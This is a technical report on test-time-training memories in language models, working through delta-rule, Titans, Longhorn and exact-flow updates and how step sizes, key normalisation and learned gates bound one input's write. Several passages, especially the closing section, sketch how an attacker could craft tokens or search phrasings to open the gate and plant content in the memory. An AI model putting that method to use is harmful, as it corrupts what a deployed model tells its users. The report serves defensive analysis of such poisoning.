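# Step-size bounds and gradient clipping as limits on what one input can write into test-time memory

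## What does it mean for one input to change a model's memory?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and must store information about earlier tokens to predict the next one. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a separate record of every earlier token in its window, so its memory grows with the text. Other models compress the text into a memory of fixed size. In some of these, the memory is a small set of neural network weights that the model keeps training as it reads, so each token or block of tokens changes the model a little. This report examines how much one token or block can change those weights and which built-in limits restrict that change.

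Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, trace this idea to the 1980s, when Hinton and Plaut combined quickly changing weights with slowly changing ones, and to the early 1990s, when Schmidhuber proposed a network that learns to generate the weight changes of a second network. Much of the recent work is called "test-time training", which *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) treats as a special case of the same idea.

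### Two sets of weights and two loops

The quickly changing weights are called the fast weights, or the memory, and are written W. All the other weights are slow weights, which stay fixed after ordinary training. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) use "inner loop" for the series of updates to W as the model reads, and "outer loop" for ordinary training, which adjusts the slow weights so that the whole model gets better at its task, such as predicting the next token.

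*Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent design that nests the two loops. During training, the inner loop changes W as the model reads a text, and the outer loop backpropagates the prediction loss through all those changes to update the slow weights. Training therefore shapes both how the model writes to its memory and how it uses what it reads back. When the model is in use, the outer loop stops and the inner loop continues. An input can then change only W, and training has already fixed the rule that determines how strongly.

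The slow weights compute three vectors from each token: a key k, the address to write at; a value v, the content to write; and a query q, the address to read from. A write changes W so that the memory returns something closer to v when given k. A read feeds q into the memory and passes the result to the rest of the network without changing W. In Sun and colleagues' layers, each token writes first and then reads from the updated memory. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order and works in chunks, which are blocks of consecutive tokens. The whole chunk reads from the old memory before it writes, so a write can affect outputs only from the next chunk onward.

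### From squared error to the delta rule

The simplest useful memory is linear. W is a matrix, and for a key k it returns the vector Wk. The error is whatever the memory still gets wrong about this key:

e = v − Wk

The inner loop needs a single number to reduce, and a common choice is half the squared length of the error:

L(W) = ½‖Wk − v‖²

To find the gradient, take the entry of W in row i and column j. It affects only the i-th component of Wk, and it does so in proportion to the j-th component of k. The derivative of L with respect to that entry is therefore (Wk − v)ᵢkⱼ. Collected into a matrix, these derivatives are (Wk − v)kᵀ, which is the same as −ekᵀ. Gradient descent moves W a short way against the gradient. With a step size β, the new memory is

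W + βekᵀ

This update is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. DeltaNet, a language-model layer, now applies it to every token. *Federated Nested Learning* (2026) derives the update in the same way.

What the rule does is easiest to see when the key has length 1. The memory's answer for k then changes from Wk to Wk + βe, or (1 − β)Wk + βv, which is a blend of the old answer and the new value. At β = 1 the new value replaces the old answer completely, and at β = 0 nothing happens. (Some papers leave out the ½ in the loss. The gradient is then twice as long, so their step size has to be doubled before anyone compares it with β.)

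Some models of this type don't use the error. Irie and Gershman list a simpler additive rule, W + vkᵀ, which comes from the loss −vᵀWk. Feng and colleagues use a loss of this kind for their chunks. With such a loss, the write doesn't depend on what W already holds, so a token that the memory could have reproduced perfectly changes W as much as one that contradicts it.

### Surprise

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, built a memory around the observation that people remember events that violate their expectations. Their measure of surprise is the gradient of the inner loss: the larger it is, the more the input differs from what came before, and the update subtracts a multiple of that gradient from the memory. Their wording is "gradient with respect to the input", but the formula only makes sense if the derivative is with respect to the memory's weights, and later work has read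 it so. (Titans also carries over part of earlier surprise through momentum, and lets old content fade through a forgetting gate.)

For the linear memory, surprise corresponds exactly to error. If we measure the size of a matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the gradient ekᵀ has size ‖e‖‖k‖, which is just ‖e‖ in Titans because it scales its keys to length 1. A token therefore writes nothing if the memory already returns the right value, and writes more the further off the returned value is. The memory in Titans is usually a network of several layers, where the gradient is the error multiplied by how sensitive the output is to each weight. *Nested Learning* (2025) extends this interpretation to ordinary training, describing the gradient as a "Local Surprise Signal" that vanishes once the loss is at its minimum.

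*Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), a piece for general readers, gives two examples of surprise. The word "cat" causes little surprise if the memory already points to an animal. A picture of a banana peel in the middle of a financial report causes a great deal, and the memory should give it priority. These examples simplify the mechanism somewhat, because the inner loss measures how badly the memory maps a token's key to the same token's value, not how improbable the next word was. The piece also says that a high gradient marks an input such as the banana peel as "important or anomalous", but the gradient doesn't distinguish between the two. A rare and true fact, a typing error and a passage that somebody planted to disrupt the model can all produce the same large gradient.

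These layers also may not store and retrieve anything in the usual sense of those words. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) retrained several models with the sign of every inner-loop gradient flipped, so each write worsened the fit between keys and values. Performance hardly changed. A language model with large-chunk updates reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 16.19 with the flipped sign and 16.43 without it. Replacing queries with keys made just as little difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the inner loop mixes features and does not memorise.

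That result probably does not fully carry over to the delta rule. The language model tested in the experiment uses an inner product as its inner loss, so if the sign of a write flips, the slow weights can learn to produce values of the opposite sign and undo the flip. In the delta rule, the flip also makes the write reinforce the old answer instead of removing it, and no choice of value can fix that. Still, the experiment is a good reason to be careful about inferring that an input is worth remembering because its gradient is large. It does not affect the calculation of how much one input changes the weights, which is the same under either reading.

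### Three measures of influence

An input's influence is the difference it makes compared with the same sequence without it. We can measure that difference in three places, and the results can be very different.

The first is the size of the write, the distance that W moves. For the delta rule this is β‖e‖‖k‖.

The second meaning is the change in what the memory returns for a given query q. Right after the write, the answer for q has shifted by βe(kᵀq), where kᵀq is the overlap between the address written to, k, and the address read from, q. The overlap is largest in size when k and q point along the same line and zero when they are at right angles. The shift is at most as long as the write size times the length of q, so limiting the write size also limits the shift. But a small shift at one query does not show that the write was small.

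An empty memory returns zero for every key, so when it receives the key k = (1, 0), the error is the value itself. With a step size of 0.5, a value of length 1 gives a write of size 0.5, and a value of length 10 gives a write of size 5.

| Value | Size of write | Length returned for q = (1, 0) | Length returned for q = (0.6, 0.8) | Length returned for q = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| length 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
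| length 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The large write doesn't change what the memory returns for the unrelated query (0, 1). If the value of length 10 arrives a second time at the same key, the memory already returns 5, so the error is 5 and the write is 2.5. The step size β was 0.5 throughout, so limiting β does not by itself limit the write.

A change in the memory may not change the model's answers. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports that after a single fast-weight step on a new fact, the model answered questions about the fact no better than if it had never seen it. Feng and colleagues prove that when a token and its successor appear once in a text and the token later returns, the write raises the expected score of the right successor and leaves the expected scores of all other tokens almost unchanged. The proof assumes that different tokens have nearly orthogonal embeddings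 and that unrelated positions contribute nothing on average. These assumptions are reasonable for ordinary text but cannot be relied on for text chosen to break them.

The third measure is what remains of the change after many more tokens. Suppose that two copies of a linear memory differ by a matrix D because one of them read an extra token, and that both then read the same continuation. Many designs multiply the old memory by a retention factor a, between 0 and 1, before each new write. Adding that factor to the delta rule and subtracting one copy from the other gives, for each later token with key k and step size β,

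D becomes aD(I − βkkᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. The later values have cancelled out. Only two things wear the difference down: general fading, through a, and later writes at overlapping addresses, through the bracket. With a = 0.99 and no overlapping keys, the shift of length 5 in the example shrinks to about 1.8 after 100 tokens and to about 0.0002 after 1,000. With a = 1 it stays at 5 until something writes near the same key, and each write at exactly that key with β = 0.5 then halves it.

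Neighbouring fields have measures of this type. *X-VMamba* (2025), a study of image models with a recurrent state, scores each image patch by its effect on the final state. It finds that the score decays exponentially with the number of later steps, which it calls "vanishing influence". In *SinkRec*, Zhuang, Wei and colleagues (2026) score each of a user's past actions in a recommender system by its contribution, through the memory, to the current prediction. In their example, a recent run of similar travel items outweighed older food items that matched the user's actual next choice. The formula for D treats the later keys and values as given, a limit that such scores can share. In a full network, an altered answer in one layer changes the keys and values that the layers above compute. Capturing that effect requires running the whole model twice, with and without the input.

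### How long a write can last

In most published designs, the fast weights last for only one text. Sun and colleagues' layers train a new series of weights for every input sequence. Cai and colleagues return W to a learned starting point between sequences, and Feng and colleagues reset it to its pre-trained state at document boundaries to prevent leakage between documents. The effect of a bad write therefore ends with the document, unless an operator keeps the state. But Feng and colleagues test contexts of up to 256,000 tokens, and Behrouz and colleagues test contexts of more than two million. A bad write early in such a text can affect the processing of many later tokens before the reset.

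Some systems do keep the state. *M2AdaptVLA* (2026), a model that maps camera images and instructions to actions, splits its fast weights into a starting point shared by all demonstrations and an increment specific to one run. During training it carries the increment from one segment of that run to the next. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) ran a model on six bodies of text in turn, including legal opinions, patents and medical papers, with 4 million tokens of each, and did not reset the fast weights. After each stage the model predicted that kind of text better, but it often lost the gains in later stages. These measurements are averages over whole domains, so they don't rule out that one harmful association could persist at an address that later text seldom updates.

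A reset limits how long a write affects the memory, and the overlap between keys limits which keys it affects. Nothing described so far limits the size of the write. In the worked example, a value of length 1,000 would have made a write of size 500. The remaining question is which design choices limit the size of a write, and what drawbacks they have. Limiting the gradient will have at least one drawback, because a true but unexpected fact produces the same large gradient as a planted one, so the limit reduces both writes.

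## Which step sizes keep a single write under control?

A delta-rule write to a linear memory, as the previous section showed, has size

β‖k‖‖e‖

After the write, the memory returns Wk + βe(kᵀk) for the same key. Subtracting that from v gives the error that remains:

(1 − β‖k‖²)e

The product β‖k‖², which we can call the effective step, determines how well the write works. Between 0 and 1 the error shrinks, and at exactly 1 it disappears. Between 1 and 2 the memory overshoots, so the error points the other way but is still shorter than before. At 2 it is back to its old length, and beyond 2 it grows. A write therefore reduces the error only if

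0 < β‖k‖² < 2

With a key of length 2 and a step size of 0.9, the effective step is 3.6, and each write multiplies the error by −2.6. If a text repeats the same key and value five times, an error of length 1 grows to a length of about 119, even though each write is a gradient step meant to reduce the error.

The same factor scales whatever the memory already held at that address. In the earlier formula for a leftover difference D, the bracket (I − βkkᵀ) multiplies the part of D along k by 1 − β‖k‖². If every effective step is between 0 and 2, no later write can enlarge a disturbance left by an earlier input, as long as the later keys are held fixed. Above 2, ordinary text can amplify an initially small disturbance.

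Adding a retention factor a to the delta rule complicates this slightly, and Irie and Gershman list two ways to do it. In Gated DeltaNet, the memory fades before the error is measured. The error is then v − aWk, and the write multiplies it by 1 − β‖k‖² as before. In the alternative, the error is v − Wk, measured before the memory fades. Fading then adds (1 − a)Wk to the error left after the write, which no choice of β removes in general.

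### Normalised least mean squares

This is all familiar in signal processing, where the delta rule is known as the Widrow–Hoff rule or least mean squares (*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, 2024). With a fixed β, a loud signal makes k long and so increases the effective step. The usual remedy, normalised least mean squares, divides the step size by ‖k‖².

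Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, use this remedy for a language model's fast weights. Their step size is

β / (‖k‖² + λ + ε)

with β between 0 and 2. Here λ sets how quickly old memory fades, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Both terms only make the step smaller, so the effective step stays below 2 for every key. Zhang and colleagues prove that no write then raises the loss on the current pair (counting a penalty on the size of the memory when λ is above zero). They also note that this says nothing about the loss added up over the whole sequence, since a write that improves one pair can damage others.

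Normalising the step controls the remaining error but not the size of the write. Without λ and ε, the size is β‖e‖/‖k‖, which grows as the key gets shorter. With β = 0.9, a key of length 0.1 turns an error of length 1 into a write of size 9. The two constants cap the size at β‖e‖/(2√(λ + ε)), but with λ = 0 and ε at one millionth, the cap is 500β‖e‖.

### Why a ceiling on β is not enough

DeltaNet computes β with a sigmoid, so β always lies between 0 and 1. That range alone doesn't limit the write, because neither formula depends only on β. With β = 0.5 and a key of length 10, the effective step is 50 and the write multiplies the error by −49. With a key of length 1, the error shrinks, but a large value still produces a large write.

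DeltaNet closes the first of these gaps by scaling every key to length 1. The effective step is then β, the error left is (1 − β)e, and the write has size β‖e‖. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers* calls it crucial for stability that no eigenvalue of I − βkkᵀ exceeds one in size. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a particular direction. Here it is 1 for directions at right angles to k and 1 − β‖k‖² along k. The paper prints the second factor as 1 − β‖k‖, which is the same at length 1. An earlier version of DeltaNet scaled keys so that the absolute values of their entries summed to 1. That also keeps the effective step below 1, but scaling to length 1 worked better in practice. It is also easier to interpret, because at β = 1 the write erases what the memory held along k and leaves the directions at right angles to k unchanged.

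Even such an exact write lasts only until a later one uses an overlapping key, as *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) points out.

Scaling the keys doesn't limit the size of the value, or of the error, which depends on the value. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) scales the values to length 1 as well. Its rule measures how strongly the memory links k to v with a single number, vᵀWk, and moves that number towards a target. The new content in each write is then vkᵀ multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1, so no token can add content of size greater than 1. The length of a value can no longer carry information, although the gate can replace some of what is lost. The paper's stability theorem also bounds the expected size of the whole memory for a fixed step size, but it assumes that keys, values and targets arrive as independent draws from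 one fixed distribution. Ordinary text doesn't satisfy that assumption very well, and text written to disrupt the model needn't satisfy it at all.

### Overshooting on purpose

Some designs deliberately let the effective step go above 1 so that the model can solve parity, the task of reading a string of zeros and ones and reporting whether the number of ones is odd. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model of this family can't solve parity at every length with finite precision if all the eigenvalues of its memory updates are real and non-negative. Given a long string of ones, such a memory either settles or drifts in one direction, so odd and even counts eventually look the same.

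A negative eigenvalue solves the problem. Suppose each 1 in the string writes the value 0.5 to the same unit key with β = 2, and each 0 writes nothing. The memory's output then alternates between 0 and 1, starting from 0, and so gives the parity of the 1s so far. The error alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 without shrinking, which is what lets the layer track parity.

In practice the change is small. According to *DeltaProduct* (2025), doubling β is enough for DeltaNet, and also lets one layer follow a sequence of swaps between two elements. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) also links parity and permutation tracking to this wider range. In one of Grazzi and colleagues' experiments, a simpler kind of model was trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, and the wider range raised its performance on strings of 40 to 256 symbols from random guessing to a perfect score.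 They also pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with the wider range. They found that training was stable, language modelling was about as good as before, and DeltaNet had better perplexity on code and mathematics.

The wider range has two drawbacks for limiting influence, though. It doubles the largest possible write, from ‖e‖ to 2‖e‖, and a new write at the same key no longer reliably reduces the disturbance left by an old one. With β = 0.5, each new write halves that disturbance, but with β = 2 it only reverses the sign, so a stable update can preserve a bad write indefinitely.

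### Two updates that limit themselves

Scaling keys to a fixed length discards their original length, which the model might have used to encode how much a token matters. Two other updates preserve that length and still can't overshoot.

The first comes from Lei, Zhang and Poria (2025), in *Exact Flow Linear Attention*. The plain delta rule measures the gradient once, before the write, and then takes a single straight step. The trouble is that the gradient shrinks as the error shrinks, so a long straight step goes past the target. Suppose instead that the memory follows the gradient continuously for a time β, with k and v held fixed. At every moment the error falls at a rate of ‖k‖² times its current length, so after time β the error is

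exp(−β‖k‖²)e

The error only changes length along the way and never direction, so the total change in W is still a multiple of ekᵀ. Call that multiple α. A write of αekᵀ leaves an error of (1 − α‖k‖²)e, and setting this equal to the line above gives

α = (1 − exp(−β‖k‖²)) / ‖k‖²

When the effective step is small, α is almost equal to β. As the effective step grows, α approaches but never exceeds 1/‖k‖², the step size that removes the error completely.

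The second update is the implicit, or proximal, step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Longhorn*, choose the new memory W′ that minimises

‖W′ − W‖² + β‖W′k − v‖²

The first term penalises moving the memory and the second penalises remaining error. Setting the derivative to zero gives W′ = W + βe′kᵀ, where e′ is the error after the write. This is the delta rule with the later error in place of the earlier one. Multiplying by k and subtracting from v gives e′ = e − β‖k‖²e′, and so

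e′ = e / (1 + β‖k‖²)

However long the key, the error shrinks and keeps its direction. (Longhorn allows a different β for each component of the value, and the formula then holds component by component.)

The table compares these rules at β = 0.9. Each cell gives the factor that multiplies the error, followed by the size of the write when the error has length 1.

| Key length | Plain step | Normalised step, β/‖k‖² | Exact flow | Implicit step |
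|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99; 0.09 | 0.1; 9 | 0.99; 0.09 | 0.99; 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.1; 0.9 | 0.1; 0.9 | 0.41; 0.59 | 0.53; 0.47 |
| 2 | −2.6; 1.8 | 0.1; 0.45 | 0.027; 0.49 | 0.22; 0.39 |
| 10 | −89; 9 | 0.1; 0.09 | almost 0; 0.1 | 0.011; 0.099 |

Only the last two columns keep both numbers modest for short and long keys alike. We can make this precise for exact flow. The size of the write is α‖k‖‖e‖, and with s = β‖k‖² the first part of it is

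α‖k‖ = √β × (1 − exp(−s)) / √s

The fraction on the right peaks at about 0.64, when s is about 1.26, so α‖k‖ is at most about 0.64√β for any key. The same calculation for the implicit step gives a maximum of 0.5√β.

The error also depends on the key, because it contains Wk, which grows with the length of k. The exact-flow write adds new content, αvkᵀ, and removes old content, αWkkᵀ. The new content has size at most 0.64√β‖v‖. The removal can't be larger than the memory itself, because it takes out at most everything stored along k. A long key can therefore replace nearly everything stored along k, though the size of the write stays bounded. With β = 0.05 and a unit key, the plain delta rule leaves 95% of the old answer in place. With the same β and a key of length 10, less than 1% survives under exact flow and about 17% under the implicit step. A small β therefore protects old content only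 weakly unless something also limits the length of the keys.

A large value still produces a large write under both updates. In the earlier example, a value of length 1,000 with a unit key and β = 0.5 produced a write of length 500 into an empty memory. Exact flow reduces this to 393, and the implicit step reduces it to 333. Preventing such a large write requires a limit on the error or the gradient, which a later section covers.

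The implicit formula also matches Longhorn's theorem more closely than it matches the model that Liu, Wang and colleagues train. The exact update is hard to compute for many tokens in parallel, so the model replaces the matrix kkᵀ with its diagonal. Old entries still only shrink, and the limit on new content still holds, but the change to the memory is no longer proportional to the error. Suppose one row of the memory is (1, −1), the key is (1, 1) and the value is 0. The memory already returns the right answer, so the error is zero and the delta rule would write nothing. With β = 0.9, the approximate update still shrinks the row to about (0.68, −0.68).

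### Exact flow on corrupted input

Lei and colleagues tested whether a self-limiting update helps when the input is corrupted. They trained one small classifier with DeltaNet's update and another with exact flow on sequential MNIST, in which a model reads a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit as a sequence of 784 pixels and then names the digit. They corrupted the images in three ways: multiplying the pixel values by a constant, adding random noise, and dropping pixels at random.

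DeltaNet's accuracy fell quickly as the pixel values grew, while exact flow's fell much less. That fits the theory, since larger inputs produce longer keys unless the layer normalises them. Exact flow also lost accuracy more slowly under noise and dropped pixels, and its advantage was clearest when the outer loop used a high learning rate. The theory explains these results less directly, because dropping a pixel doesn't make a key longer. Part of the advantage may come from a classifier that trained better. In a separate comparison across five outer-loop learning rates, exact flow reached lower training loss and higher accuracy than DeltaNet.

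All three corruptions are random or uniform, and nobody chose them to exploit the update rule. An attacker who knew the rule would look for inputs that produce large values, or long keys at an address worth erasing, and the experiments say little about how exact flow would cope with those. (In a language model the attacker can't set the keys and values directly, only choose tokens, and the slow weights do the rest.)

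The language-model results show that the safer update doesn't have to make the model worse. Lei and colleagues trained the 340-million-parameter models on 8 billion tokens and the 1.3-billion-parameter models on 50 billion.

| Model | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, 340M | 38.09 | 96.26 |
| Exact flow, 340M | 35.26 | 79.97 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 340M | 34.93 | 72.46 |
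| Gated exact flow, 340M | 34.28 | 69.37 |
| DeltaNet, 1.3B | 18.38 | 17.29 |
| Exact flow, 1.3B | 18.30 | 16.54 |

On WikiText, the improvement is about 7% for the small model, 2% once both versions have a retention factor, and under half a percent at 1.3 billion parameters. Lei and colleagues used a single random seed, so the smallest improvement could easily be chance. The average score on nine question-answering and text-completion tasks also rose, from 50.5 to 51.8 for the larger model. For the smaller model, the paper reports a rise from 42.2 to 44.1, but the nine DeltaNet scores it lists average 43.1, not 42.2, so the real gain is about one point.

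According to the paper's appendix, exact flow performed about as well as DeltaNet when keys had unit length. This makes sense because the two updates are nearly identical for short keys, and with unit keys a model can make up most of the difference by learning a different β. The consistent gains appeared only after Lei and colleagues scaled the keys up by the square root of their dimension, which was 128. If the scaling starts from unit keys, ‖k‖² becomes 128, and even β = 0.05 leaves only 0.2% of the old error. The configuration that improved perplexity therefore also lets a single token easily overwrite whatever is stored at its address. Lei and colleagues add that the same scaling can make the plain delta rule unstable.

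### Memories with more than one layer

The stability interval has a simple form because the loss of a linear memory has the same curvature everywhere. Zhang and colleagues state that if the curvature of a loss is never more than L, any gradient step with a step size between 0 and 2/L lowers the loss, unless the gradient is zero. For the linear memory, L is ‖k‖², which the model can calculate from the key before it writes. Titans and several other designs use a memory of two or more layers, where the curvature depends on the memory's current weights.

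The smallest possible example has two weights and single numbers for the key and value. The memory returns w₂w₁k. One gradient step on both weights changes the error from e to

(1 − βk²(w₁² + w₂²) − β²ek³w₁w₂)e

The factor now depends on the current weights and the error. Set k = 1, β = 0.5 and both weights to 1, so the memory returns 1. If the value is 1.5, the write shrinks the error from 0.5 to about −0.06. If the value is 11, the error goes from 10 to −25. A large error alone can therefore make the update unstable, even with the same key and step size, whereas in a linear memory a large value makes the write larger but never unstable.

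The weights can do the same. An error of 1 becomes −0.25 when both weights are 1, and −10.25 when both are 3. A step size that was safe at the start of a document may therefore become unsafe after other inputs have enlarged the weights. Unit-length keys don't prevent this, and deeper networks generally have no closed formula for the stable range. The two self-limiting updates also lose their simple form. Exact flow would require solving a nonlinear differential equation for every token, and the implicit step would require solving a nonlinear equation.

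One workaround is to treat each layer as a separate linear memory. In *ParaTTT* (2026), the key for each hidden layer is the activation that enters it, and the delta-rule version scales that key to length 1. The erasing part of the write is then stable as long as the layer's step size is within the stable range. But the new content is the backpropagated error times the unscaled activation, so a large activation can still produce a large write. And because all the layers change at once, choosing a safe step for each one separately doesn't guarantee that the whole memory's error goes down.

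## Who decides how large the step is?

So far, the calculations have treated β as given. Most recent designs compute it for each token with a small function learned in the outer loop. The function is fixed after training, but the token is its input, so whoever writes the text also affects how strongly that text changes the memory.

Sun and colleagues compute the step size as

η(x) = η_base · σ(θ·x)

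where η is their symbol for the inner-loop step size. The vector x represents the token as it enters the layer, θ is a vector of slow weights, and θ·x is a single score. The sigmoid σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1: a score of −3 becomes about 0.05, 0 becomes 0.5, and 3 becomes about 0.95. The base rate η_base then sets the ceiling, which is 1 for the linear memory and 0.1 for the MLP memory, a small network with two layers. Their loss leaves out the ½, so these ceilings correspond to β = 2 and β = 0.2. A lower ceiling makes sense for the MLP memory, where a large error or large weights can make an otherwise safe step unstable.

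Sun and colleagues also describe η(x) as a gate on the gradient, but the gate doesn't depend on the gradient's size. Its score is computed from x and not from W, so the step size is the same whether the memory already returns the right value or a completely wrong one. A low gate value can keep a surprising token's write small, but only because the outer loop has trained the gate to give low scores to similar vectors.

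In a 125-million-parameter model, replacing the fixed rate with this learned one lowered perplexity from 12.35 to 11.99, a useful improvement of about 3%. The change let the outer loop choose a better average rate and also let the rate vary between tokens, so the result doesn't separate the two effects.

### Other gates in Titans and ParaTTT

Titans also computes its step size from the token and uses it to control how much of the current surprise enters the update. Behrouz and colleagues restrict the forgetting gate to between 0 and 1 but give no range for the step size, so the update rule alone sets no upper limit. Any limit would have to come from the function an implementation uses to compute the step size. The paper also suggests sharing one step size across each chunk, which speeds up training but makes the model less expressive, although its own experiments use a separate step size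 for every token.

Limiting the step size in Titans would still leave two other ways for a token to have a large effect. The first is momentum, which carries a fraction of each update into the next, and that fraction also depends on the token. If it stays at 0.9, one token's gradient enters the memory at full strength, then at 0.9 of it, then at 0.81, and so on. Without forgetting, and with the later gradients held fixed, these contributions add up to 10 times the first write. The second is the forgetting gate, which Behrouz and colleagues note can clear the entire memory as it approaches 1, so a single token could erase nearly everything without a large write. Bounding one token's influence therefore requires limits on all three gates.

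*ParaTTT* gives each layer of the memory its own rate, the sigmoid of a learned linear function of the token, so every rate lies between 0 and 1. The last layer, called the readout, receives an input of length at most 1, so its effective step stays below 1 and a readout write on its own can't overshoot, whatever the text. The hidden layer, however, receives the key, which has length √128, or about 11.3, in the language models. When its rate is near 1, its write can be almost 11.3 times as large as the error signal that reaches it.

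*ParaTTT* also shows that training doesn't necessarily keep learned rates in the range that a proof assumes. One of its theorems gives conditions under which its fast parallel computation converges to the exact token-by-token result. With the models' activation function, values of length up to 1 and a retention factor of up to 0.99, these conditions require every rate to stay below about 0.001. The trained models' rates and retention factors don't meet the theorem's conditions. The parallel computation still agreed closely with the exact one on sequences of 512 tokens, and less closely on longer documents, but these measurements don't guarantee agreement on other text.

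### The ceiling and the usual value

A sigmoid gate has a ceiling that holds for every input, but the values it usually takes may be much lower. Those lower values result from what the outer loop learned on training text, and the gate is not guaranteed to stay near them when the text is unusual.

Suppose a linear memory uses keys of length 1, and its gate is typically about 0.05 but can reach 1. For an error of length 1, a typical write has size 0.05 and replaces 5% of the memory's old answer for that key, while a write with the gate at 1 is 20 times as large and replaces the whole answer. Twenty typical writes of the same key-value pair would replace only about 64% of it. If an unusual token drives the gate to 1 and also produces an error of length 10, its write is 200 times the typical size.

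A worst-case analysis therefore has to use the ceiling, even if nobody has seen the gate come close to it. Averages from ordinary documents help predict how the memory behaves on similar documents, but they are little help in predicting how it handles a passage that somebody has chosen because it opens the gate.

We can sometimes calculate a lower ceiling from the trained weights. Suppose the score is θ·x + b, where b is a learned constant, and a normalisation layer fixes the length of x at 32. Since θ·x can't exceed the product of the two lengths, the score is at most b + 32‖θ‖. With b = −2.94, a token for which θ·x is zero gets a gate of 0.05. If θ has length 0.1, the gate can't exceed 0.56 for any token. If θ has length 0.2, the limit is 0.97. A developer could keep θ short during training to enforce a lower ceiling, but the gate would then vary less between tokens.

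### Fixed and token-dependent rates in an image model

A token-dependent step size is not always an improvement. In *ViT3*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) compared eight settings of the inner step size in an image classifier. They started from DeiT-S, a Transformer for images, and replaced its attention blocks with test-time training layers, each with a two-layer memory. Each test-time training layer combined the gradients of all the image's tokens into one write. They trained one model per setting on ImageNet-1K, a standard set of labelled photographs, for 300 passes through the data.

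| Inner step size | Accuracy (%) | Outer-loop training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.5 | completed |
| 0.2 | 78.1 | completed |
| 0.5 | 78.7 | completed |
| 1.0 | 78.9 | completed |
| 2.0 | 78.9 | completed |
| 5.0 | 76.7 | diverged; best score before that |
| 10.0 | 76.9 | diverged; best score before that |
| Token-dependent, ceiling 1.0 | 78.7 | completed |

The token-dependent rate used the same kind of sigmoid gate as Sun and colleagues' layers. It scored 0.2 points below the fixed rate of 1.0 and the same as the fixed rate of 0.5, which is the value a sigmoid gives when its input is zero. The 0.2-point difference could easily come from chance variation between training runs, so it doesn't show that the gate did harm. But the results give no sign that the gate learned to pick out the tokens worth writing.

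This is consistent with the perplexity gain in Sun and colleagues' language model. Their layers read text in order and write once every 16 tokens, so a gate can give some parts of a document more weight than others, whereas the image model makes a single write from the whole image. The two experiments also started from different fixed rates, and a gate helps more when the fixed rate is poor.

Accuracy varied by only 0.2 points across rates from 0.5 to 2.0. This may be partly because the outer loop can adjust other parts of the model to suit the rate.

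### How the outer loop can undo a small step

Han and colleagues point out that changing the lengths of the keys and values can offset a change in step size. In the delta rule, if the keys and values become 10 times longer and β becomes 100 times smaller, every write stays exactly the same. The slow weights compute k and v, so ordinary training can lengthen them without anyone intending it. A designer who lowers β from 1 to 0.01 to protect the memory may therefore end up with the same memory as before.

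In practice the compensation may be incomplete. The step-size comparison appears to use an inner-product loss, whose gradient is proportional to the value, so values 10 times longer would exactly offset a rate of 0.1, even in a two-layer memory. Yet the model with a rate of 0.1 finished 1.4 points below the one with a rate of 1.0. Han and colleagues suggest that such rescaling can be hard to learn, or can conflict with normalisation layers and the weights' initial scale. A small rate may therefore reduce influence somewhat, but we can't tell by how much from the rate alone.

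Fixing the length of the keys, as DeltaNet does, makes a limit on β more effective, because longer keys can no longer compensate for a smaller step. Longer values still can, unless the design bounds them too. Even then, the rest of the network can amplify what the memory returns. One variant of Titans, for example, normalises the memory's output before combining it with the output of attention, so a small write to a nearly empty memory could still make up most of the memory's normalised output.

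The slow weights can adapt to a limit only during training, so changing the rate afterwards can be much more disruptive. In a control experiment in *ParaTTT*, setting the hidden layer's rates to zero in a trained 340-million-parameter model raised its WikiText perplexity from 25.46 to 61.3. In a variant whose readout started from zero, the same change raised perplexity only from 26.06 to 26.28. An operator who wants to make a trained model's memory harder to change therefore can't assume that lowering the rate is safe.

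*VITA* (2025), which adapts a small module inside a vision-language model at test time, also found a narrow useful range. With one gradient step, its validation score was 0.454 at a rate of 0.01, 0.783 at 0.1 and 0.299 at 1.0. The image classifier, by contrast, had a broad plateau. We would expect this difference if the rest of VITA's model suited only one rate, but the sweep doesn't isolate that cause. Ten steps at 0.01 scored 0.781, almost the same as one step at 0.1, so a lower rate offers little protection if the model takes more steps.

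### Can a learned gate ignore junk?

The case for learned gates is that the outer loop penalises writes that make later predictions worse. If training text contains page numbers, broken formatting or repeated advertisements, the model can learn to take small steps on them and larger steps on names and definitions. A fixed step size treats every token alike, so making it small enough for junk also weakens the writes from useful text.

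The available results support this only indirectly. Sun and colleagues report a drop in perplexity, which shows that a learned rate helps on average but not which tokens receive small steps. *Vision-TTT* (2026) reports that image tokens with more meaningful content produce larger gradients after training. This suggests that training can make writes larger for meaningful parts of an image, but the result concerns gradients, not a gate.

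The opposing argument is that anyone who can choose the text can also influence the gate, because the score is a function of the token's vector. In the higher layers that vector also carries information about earlier tokens, so an attacker could use earlier words to raise the score of a planted statement. With access to the model's weights, they could compute the gate for thousands of phrasings and keep the one that produces the largest gate value. Training gives little protection against phrasings that almost never occur in the training text, because they contribute almost nothing to the average loss that the outer loop reduces.

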